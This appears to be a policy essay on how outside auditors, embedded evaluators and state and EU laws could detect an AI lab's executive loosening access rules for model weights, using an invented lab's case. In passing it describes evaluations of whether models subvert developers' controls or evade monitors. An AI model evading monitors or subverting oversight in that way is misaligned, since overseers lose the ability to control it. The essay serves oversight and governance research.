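The log would also help with changes missing from the list the accountant samples. The company usually provides that list, and she cannot select a change that was left off it. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on Controls at a Service Organization* (2018), a guide for accountants, has ten paragraphs on whether the data behind such tests is reliable. At the invented lab, the accountant could check the list against checkpoints signed by outside witnesses, and then compare the log with the live systems.

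### A loosening that followed the procedure

Entry 6 might pass even if the accountant tested every change. The chief executive files a request to reduce the approvals for weight exports from two to one. The managers responsible for the rule approve it, an engineer tests the new setting, and a colleague puts it into effect. The change has the authorisation, documentation, testing and approval that CC8.1 requires.

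The accountant then checks the exports themselves, comparing each with the rule in force at the time, as an alarm for violations would. She finds no exceptions.

To put this more exactly, let $P_t$ be the access policy at time $t$, and let $A(P_t)$ be the set of everything it allows, including who may act, with whose approval, and under what monitoring. For each action $x_t$ that she tests, the accountant checks whether

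$$x_t \in A(P_t).$$

An employee who breaks the rules puts $x_t$ outside the set. The chief executive enlarges the set instead.

Real reports show how much control managers can have over the rules. METR's management, executive team and control owners authorise changes to its security procedures. Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024) describes a company, which makes data tools for machine learning, where one person has even more power. The chief technology officer sets the minimum security standards and decides how staff check compliance with them. He alone can approve exceptions to the ban on using confidential data in tests. This is natural in a small company, and nothing in the report suggests that he misused his power. But an accountant who tests compliance with his standards is testing against rules that he can change.

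The auditor also has to judge whether the controls are suitably designed, and CC6.3 lists segregation of duties as something companies should consider. She could therefore object that one approver is too few for something as valuable as model weights. But she assesses the design against the promises the company has made. METR, for example, promises to restrict unauthorised users from information that their role doesn't require. A lab that promised only this could argue that it still keeps the promise with one approver. If it had promised customers that two people would approve every export, requiring only one would break a specific commitment, and she would have a much stronger case.

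### Management override

Management override is accountants' term for senior managers' ability to get around controls that bind everyone else. Auditors of financial statements have to address it directly. For US public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) fraud standard, *AS 2401*, requires auditors to examine journal entries (additions and adjustments to the accounts), look for bias in management's estimates, and ask whether unusual transactions have a real business purpose.

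These tests do not catch everything. An audit's limitations matter more when managers commit fraud, as Journal of Accountancy's *A refresher on fraud and responsibility for detection* explains, and the board has a duty to consider whether managers might override controls.

SOC 2 examinations fall under separate attestation standards, which require accountants to consider the risk of fraud, ask about it and respond to what they find, but do not prescribe a comparable set of override tests. The AICPA's criterion CC3.3 requires the company to consider fraud in its own risk assessment, which METR does at least once a year. Insight Assurance also warned in its opinion that people can circumvent any system of controls.

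An accountant could use the same method as a financial auditor. Entry 6 resembles a large manual adjustment that a chief executive makes to the accounts just before year-end. With a complete log, the accountant could find every change that a senior manager requested, that skipped the usual queue, or that someone reversed within a few days.

The comparison fails at the next step because no outside document can show the accountant how many approvers an export should have. In a financial audit, she can use a letter from the bank to show that a chief executive inflated his company's cash. An override test would lead her to entry 6, but she would have no basis in the lab's own policy for calling it improper.

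### Whether the report must mention the change

A change may have to appear in a Type 2 report even if it passes every test. According to BDO, management must describe significant changes made to its system and controls during the period if they are relevant to the company's promises and requirements. The AICPA's guide covers both the testing of changed controls and descriptions that leave out relevant changes. If the accountant finds that management has hidden an important change, she can object in her opinion.

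If the invented lab's report covers weight storage, and the lab has promised to protect the weights, management should probably disclose that it halved the number of approvers. But management first decides what is "significant" and "relevant", and a chief executive who restored the old rule after a week could argue that the change was neither. A Type 1 report doesn't require this disclosure, because it describes a single day.

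A separate rule requires companies to disclose security incidents only if they had a material impact, according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019). It would not require them to disclose a loosened access policy that led to no known theft.

A careful customer might compare two years' reports, notice that "two authorised people" had become "an authorised person", and ask why. But reports often describe controls more loosely than that. METR requires changes to be "authorized, formally documented, tested, reviewed, and approved" before they go live, but doesn't specify how many people must approve them. A lab that described its exports this way could drop the second approver without changing the description.

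### Who gets the report, and when

Insight Assurance restricts the use of METR's report to METR's management, current and prospective users, certain business partners, the accountants who serve them, and regulators. This excludes journalists, outside researchers and most employees, although METR put the report online. When the AICPA drafted a similar restriction for another kind of report on service companies, GAO objected that it would cause problems for government bodies. KPMG's *SOC reporting details* describes SOC 3 reports as shorter and more suitable for general distribution, but they omit the detailed test results, where a reader would be most likely to find signs that an access policy had been loosened.

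Readers also have to wait for these reports. Insight Assurance signed METR's report 137 days after the date it describes. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) came out 70 days after the end of a six-month period, so a change from the first day would have been more than eight months old. OpenAI's latest report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, so a customer would have waited at least a year to read about anything that happened at the start of that period. These delays are all much longer than the 44 hours it takes to export the invented lab's weights.

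OpenAI's previous report covered the period up to June 30, 2025, so there is no gap between its last two reports. Other companies' reports cover much shorter periods, such as the three months in Fragment's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025). A company that bought one such report each year would leave nine months untested. The AICPA lets companies display its logo for only 12 months after a report, which encourages them to renew, but the next period does not have to begin where the last one ended.

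Companies often cover a gap between audit periods with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed since the last report. No accountant tests that statement. A chief executive who knew the dates could loosen the export rule the day after one period ended and restore it before the next one began.

### An audit against a fixed baseline

An accountant could detect approved changes that loosened the access policy by comparing the current policy with an older one that management cannot rewrite. On an agreed date, the hypothetical lab would give her its complete access policy and a list of everyone's rights. She would keep a copy as the baseline, $B$, and the lab would put a hash of it in the log. The lab could replace $B$ only with the consent of someone outside management, such as a committee of independent directors.

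Besides checking that staff obeyed the current policy, she would work out what the current policy allows that the baseline did not:

$$L_t = A(P_t) \setminus A(B).$$

If $L_t$ is empty, the policy is no looser than the baseline. After entry 6, $L_t$ contains every export with a single approval, regardless of who approved the change. If the lab keeps its policy as code, a program can do most of this comparison.

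A single comparison at the end of the year would miss a rule that the lab loosened in March and restored in April. The report should therefore also list every loosening during the period, including temporary ones, policy exceptions and uses of emergency access. The accountant would compile the list from the full log. For entry 6, it might look like this:

| Item | What the accountant found |
|---|---|
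| Baseline rule | Two approvers from different teams |
| New rule | One approver |
| Requested by | The chief executive |
| Stated reason | Forty exports for a data-centre move |
| Evidence for the reason | A signed contract with the new data centre |
| Dates in force | October 5 to October 12 |
| Use while in force | 41 exports |

An ordinary SOC 2 test would find nothing wrong with any of the 41 exports, but after seeing the list, the accountant would ask where the last export went.

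The audit scope would have to name weight storage, training systems, helpful-only models, monitoring settings, and the software that enforces access. The audit periods would have to follow each other without gaps. The accountant should also notify the board within a day or so when the log shows a serious loosening of access policy, rather than waiting for the annual report.

Accountants could do much of this under existing arrangements. KPMG describes a "SOC2+" option that adds criteria to the standard ones, and a lab could use it to include the baseline. AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) allows an accountant to measure something against criteria without management measuring it first. That suits a comparison of two policies, because the accountant does not need to start from the chief executive's claim that nothing was loosened. The AICPA also offers an examination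 of an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme, which the U.S. Department of Labor's *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans* (2022) compares with SOC 2.

When no law or contract requires a particular kind of examination, the choice generally depends on the party that hires the accountant and on what the report's users need, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents audit firms. A chief executive who controls the hiring could therefore avoid the stricter audit by choosing a narrower scope or omitting the baseline. To prevent this, the independent directors could appoint the accountant instead, or a large customer could require the baseline in its contract.

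The independent directors would need technical advice before accepting a baseline, because any right the chief executive already held when they accepted it would never count as a loosening.

A baseline also goes out of date. After two years of new teams, products and data centres, $L_t$ might contain hundreds of harmless differences, and a reader could easily overlook entry 6 among them. The directors could adopt a new baseline each year, but if a lab then went from five approvers to four, then three, then two, each report would show only one small step. The accountant should therefore also keep comparing the most important rules with the original baseline.

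Labs should also remain free to try stricter rules. Suppose the invented lab requires three approvers for a month, finds the delays too long and returns to two. The return is a loosening and belongs on the list, but the accountant should note that the rule is still as strict as the baseline. Without that note, the lab would have a reason not to try a third approver.

Like the log, the full list would go only to the directors and other cleared readers. A public version could report how many loosenings were still in force at the end of the period and how many had a stated reason the accountant could not confirm.

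## Whether outside auditors see enough and report what they find

At the invented lab, an accountant has compared the access policy with a fixed baseline and found entry 6 and the 41 exports made under it. The data-centre move explains 40 of them. If the chief executive chose the accountant's firm and approves its fee, the accountant has a reason to treat the remaining export as a clerical matter.

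An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Even if she takes no fee, the lab decides which systems she sees and can usually ask her to cut parts of what she writes.

### Who pays for a true report

In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measure the emissions of industrial plants and send their readings to the pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested what would change if plants could do neither.

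The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

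Auditors under the old rules systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

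A crude model explains why. Let $f$ be what a client's goodwill is worth to the auditor, $q$ the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and $\ell$ what she loses if that happens. A false report pays when

$$f > q\,\ell.$$

Under the old rules, $f$ was a large part of an auditor's income and $q$ was close to zero. Random assignment and the central fund removed most of $f$, and the repeat measurements raised $q$. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

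A lab's independent directors could copy the whole package by drawing the accountant's name from a list of qualified firms, paying her from a fund to which several labs contribute, and hiring a second firm to repeat part of her work. Repeating an audit is easier for a log than for a chimney's emissions because the log's old entries are still there to check. A second accountant who replays them should get the same list of changes that loosened access as the first.

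Auditors can miss things for reasons other than money. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to report on its privacy controls every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017. It did not flag that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which Facebook had learned in December 2015. The FTC's later order, which came with a $5 billion penalty in 2019, forbids the assessor to rely mainly on management's assertions and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

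That order addresses a weakness that a SOC 2 report on the invented lab would share, since SOC 2 also starts from management's own account of its controls. Even an honest accountant is of little use if they only ask the chief executive whether anything important has changed and record the answer.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor needs to see depends on how much she is willing to assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its several dozen co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the groups that now work inside labs.

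At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. As the level rises, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company's systems, procedures and risks.

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice in AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
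- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction and is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 is the level at which the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

The most important case here is a chief executive who hides a loosened export rule. This deceives the auditor about something significant, so it is covered by the level that nobody can yet reach. An AAL-1 auditor at the invented lab would probably read the policy document the lab gave her, which might still require two approvers after an engineer had changed the software. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for the log and question the engineers, but someone could still have hidden a second key service from her.

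The gap may be narrower for access rules than for AI safety in general. An auditor would need science that does not exist to rule out deception about whether a model has dangerous goals. Ruling out deception about how many people must approve an export requires a complete log, checkpoints outside the lab and a key service that rejects unlogged policies. Engineers know how to build these, but the lab has to agree to install them.

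Brundage and colleagues also argue against treating an audit as a document that stays true until the next one. AI systems change constantly, and a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to carry its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They would match the rhythm of the work to its subject:

| What changes | How often to look | Equivalent at the invented lab |
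|---|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture | Periodic deep assessment | Who sits in the approving roles, and who appointed them |
| Major events, such as releases and serious incidents | A review that the event triggers | A reorganisation, or a week of emergency access |
| Fast-moving technical settings, such as drifting configurations | Continuous automated monitoring | The number of approvals for a weight export |

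Suppose the accountant reports that exports need two approvers, and lists the policy's hash as the assumption behind that conclusion. When entry 6 takes effect, the hash changes and the conclusion lapses the same day. A customer who checks the report's status online would see that one of its conclusions no longer holds, but not which rule changed or how.

The proposal's scope would cover the invented lab's problem. One of its four categories of risk is information security, which includes theft of a model, and auditors would have access to governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors would also disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods before moving between a lab and an audit firm, and work under standard terms so that a lab cannot shop for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would do the job that the returning engineers did in Gujarat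 and could revoke an audit firm's accreditation.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), they would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models.

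A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit whose SOC 2 report is public, had begun to receive such access. Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

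These terms improved on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a company report for METR, using only that report. Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither. A favourable review is weaker evidence when readers know the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

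In its first large assessment from inside an AI company, METR measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also reviewed benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly to analyse data.

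Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR had better access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models.

That access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. An evaluator with the permission log could similarly check a lab's public description of its access approvals against the log entries.

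METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether a finding depended on them. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

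Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but he gave the same reason for them and said the details were commercially sensitive. The argument is serious coming from a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, but a company could make it about almost anything it wanted to keep private.

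### Does METR report bad news?

METR's published reviews suggest that outside auditors do report what they find. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It found that Anthropic's own evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

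So an outside body can publicly contradict a lab and still be invited back. Both disagreements were about the quality of an argument, though, and neither involved an accusation against a named executive. An evaluator who found entry 6 and the unexplained export would face much more pressure.

Gyges thinks METR could not withstand pressure because it has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

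The criticism about money is weaker. METR is funded by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by frontier labs' employees or at their direction. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Whether the free tokens amount to dependence is a matter of how well METR could work without them and whether it would hesitate to risk losing them.

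Access can sway an evaluator as a fee can. In the Gujarat model, $f$ was the client's future business. For an embedded evaluator, it includes the next assessment, the desk in the office and the standing that comes with both. A central fund would not remove that part of $f$, but a contract that lets the evaluator stay for a fixed term, whatever she publishes, would remove some of it. No outside engineer repeats METR's measurements, so $q$ depends largely on leaks and on how much METR values its reputation.

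### OpenAI's four evaluators

On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. Alongside METR they are Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their assignments differ from one another and from METR's work at Anthropic:

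| Evaluator | Subject | What it sees | Staff and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up research | Unreleased models' scores, training metrics, staffing data, interviews | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Selected models and training stages, training data, monitoring systems and alerts | Six people, four months |
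| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), then its monitoring | Versions of the model during that run, transcripts, monitoring records | Two planned assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; selected tests and transcripts | Six weeks from early December |
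| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through models' internal workings | Model internals | Embedded interpretability researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of its terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

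OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take a complaint to that committee directly. At the invented lab, the right to complain directly would matter more than most of the other terms, because a finding about the chief executive could reach people who do not report to him.

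Apollo's rules on publication are unusually specific. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's rights to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

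Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

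Critics objected within days that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

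OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

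By December 4 one of the evaluators was complaining too. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had announced a much wider inquiry into whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs while OpenAI uses models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Researchers at Nightingale warned that these limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

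In describing the pilot, OpenAI lists models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. EconoTimes reported no direct reply from OpenAI to Meinke. OpenAI's and Meinke's accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could provide everything on its list for only one stage of one model's training. OpenAI had also split Apollo's work into two stages and specified access mainly for the first, so part of the disagreement may concern work that has not started.

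The public knows about the dispute only because Apollo kept the right to talk about its limits. If OpenAI had prohibited that, outsiders would have read a narrow report in the spring without knowing that its writers had wanted to look further. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

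### Would any of them notice entry 6?

None of the five assignments is about permission changes. Four deal with how models behave or how well a lab tests and monitors them, and the other deals with the speed of research. Auditors would discover only by accident that an executive had rewritten the export rule.

METR's planned monitoring assessment at OpenAI comes closest to an outside audit that could detect a change in access policy. If a chief executive had switched off monitoring for one project, an evaluator who tested the monitors might find sessions with no records and ask why. Apollo may also look at monitoring systems and the alerts they raise. But Apollo is looking for models that evade their monitors, so it might reasonably set aside a gap that a human had authorised.

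An evaluator at Anthropic could cite Amodei's wording, since restrictions on model weights are surely among the company's "safety practices and commitments". But the wording refers to "adherence", and a chief executive who has properly amended the rule still adheres to it. Like the accountant, the evaluator would need a baseline and the right to report that the rule itself has become weaker.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company's procedures and controls often affect risk as much as the model does, which is a good reason to widen what outside auditors examine. Certifying that OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitors work means little if one manager can exclude a project from them the following week.

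Access rules are specific enough for an outside evaluator to check. "Two people from different teams must approve any export of model weights" is a structured claim, and an evaluator could test it in an afternoon with a dummy file. Some evaluators still worry that this kind of checking is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a member of METR's staff writing for herself, objects to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She is right about the risk that humans lose control of AI, which nobody has a settled method to measure.

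The staffing objection is also weaker here. If the invented lab logs four rule changes a week and each entry takes ten minutes to read, an evaluator needs 40 minutes a week to read them, plus time for follow-up questions.

Suppose the engineer on the second team has just learned that exports no longer need her consent, and she wants to tell an evaluator. Under rules like Apollo's, if she is not on the approved list, the evaluator has to notify the lab before they can talk in detail. The chief executive might then know she had come forward while the evaluator still did not know what she had to say. The evaluator also could not publish her account unless the lab attested to it.

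A tamper-evident log would help with the second problem. If the engineer had kept a proof of entry 6, the evaluator could establish the loosening without the lab's confirmation. The lab could still ask her to redact the entry as confidential, so she would also need the right to say that she had found a loosening.

### What a redaction notice tells the reader

The right to disclose that redactions mattered is valuable, but it gives a weaker signal the more often a lab redacts for innocent reasons. Let $B$ mean that the year's log contains a serious loosening that the lab wants to hide, and $R$ that the evaluator reports a redaction affecting her conclusions. By Bayes' rule,

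$$P(B \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(R \mid B)\,P(B) + P(R \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)}.$$

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a lab hid a loosening of its access policy in a given year, and she expects a redaction notice in 90 per cent of the years when that happens. A notice raises her estimate only to about 9 per cent if the lab also redacts something important in half of the years without a hidden loosening, but to 49 per cent if it does so in one such year in twenty.

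Readers can currently expect heavy redaction wherever an assessment discusses research methods, so they can learn little about access rules from a general notice of redaction. Evaluators could fix this by reporting permission changes in a separate section, modeled on the monitor's monthly statement, and adding the number of redactions the lab required there. That section would rarely contain commercial secrets, so a redaction in it would deserve attention.

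### Why labs limit access

Labs have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. Every evaluator with employee-like access is another person a spy could recruit or steal from, and the evaluator's employer may have weaker security than the lab. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

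The theft of a key to an unreleased model, or of a list of the people who can access a lab's weights, would have been much more serious. To guard against such losses, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, as it described in February (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. Some risk remains despite these precautions.

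The security argument still justifies less secrecy about permission changes than about most other things a lab does. To check entry 6, an evaluator only has to read a log and compare it with some settings. She doesn't need the weights, her own copy of the log, or the ability to change anything. She could read the entries in a locked room, on a lab computer with no network connection to her office. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material with only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to show directly. A lab that controlled the summarising model could have it omit entry 6, so the evaluator should also pick some entries herself and read them in full.

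Commercial secrecy is an even weaker reason. The details that Anthropic withheld could help a rival train better models faster, but an entry like "Approvals 2 changed to 1" could not. The entry could help a thief, which is a reason to delay publishing it until the lab has restored the rule, but not to keep it from the board or from an evaluator who has already passed the lab's screening.

A lab might also refuse because it fears embarrassment over harmless exceptions. That fear is reasonable when an evaluator can publish a raw count of loosenings and a newspaper can put it in a headline. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the lab correct factual errors and add its explanation before publication. This would address most of the concern, provided the lab could not also change the conclusion.

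### What the White House accord requires

Labs have promised more outside scrutiny than their current agreements deliver. According to Anthropic's summary of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says its four pilots fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the pilots fall short of what Altman had promised separately.

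The "or" gives a company a wide choice of partners. It could choose an accountant who tests whether staff follow the current rules, or researchers who study how models behave, and neither would ordinarily report that an executive had loosened a rule. A pledge to have a partner also doesn't settle who selects that partner, which systems the partner may see, or what the company may cut from the report. A lab could honour the pledge without showing its permission log to anyone outside.

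The missing terms could be added to an evaluator's contract in a few sentences. At the invented lab, the evaluator would have the right to read every change to the rules on weights, training systems, unrestricted models and monitoring within a day, and to compare the log with the live settings. She could report a loosening of the rules to the independent directors without telling the chief executive first, and publish the number of loosenings she had found.

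An executive who wants to loosen the export rule could still terminate the auditor's contract first. The contract should therefore require 60 days' notice, keep her access open throughout that period, and let her publish the fact that the lab has dismissed her.

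## Laws that require companies to report changes

Unlike contract terms like these, a statute applies whether or not a lab agrees to it. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier labs to report certain changes and incidents, and the European Union has a voluntary code with similar duties. Entry 6 at the invented lab could fall outside all three, because they mostly cover published documents and serious incidents, and a loosened access rule may be neither.

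### What the three texts require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

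A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

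The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, copies most of this wording but shortens the main deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Companies report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The large developers share the office's costs, much as a central fund paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

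The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety and security framework, and send each update with a changelog within five business days. They must defend against insider threats and review at least every six months who is authorised to access unreleased model weights. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act some other way.

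| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the framework | Public, within 30 days | Public, within 30 days | AI Office, within 5 business days |
| Serious incident | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

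The American penalties are small for companies of this size. If the invented lab has $10 billion in annual revenue, it takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes, and its maximum European penalty would be $300 million.

### Which duties are in force

SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's law and the requirement that large developers register with the state both take effect on January 1, 2027, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start imposing fines.

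Federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (National Law Review). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, circulated a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

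On November 17, despite both drafts, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's attorney general, who alone can sue for the civil penalties in the table, had taken OpenAI to court two days earlier, alleging that it endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

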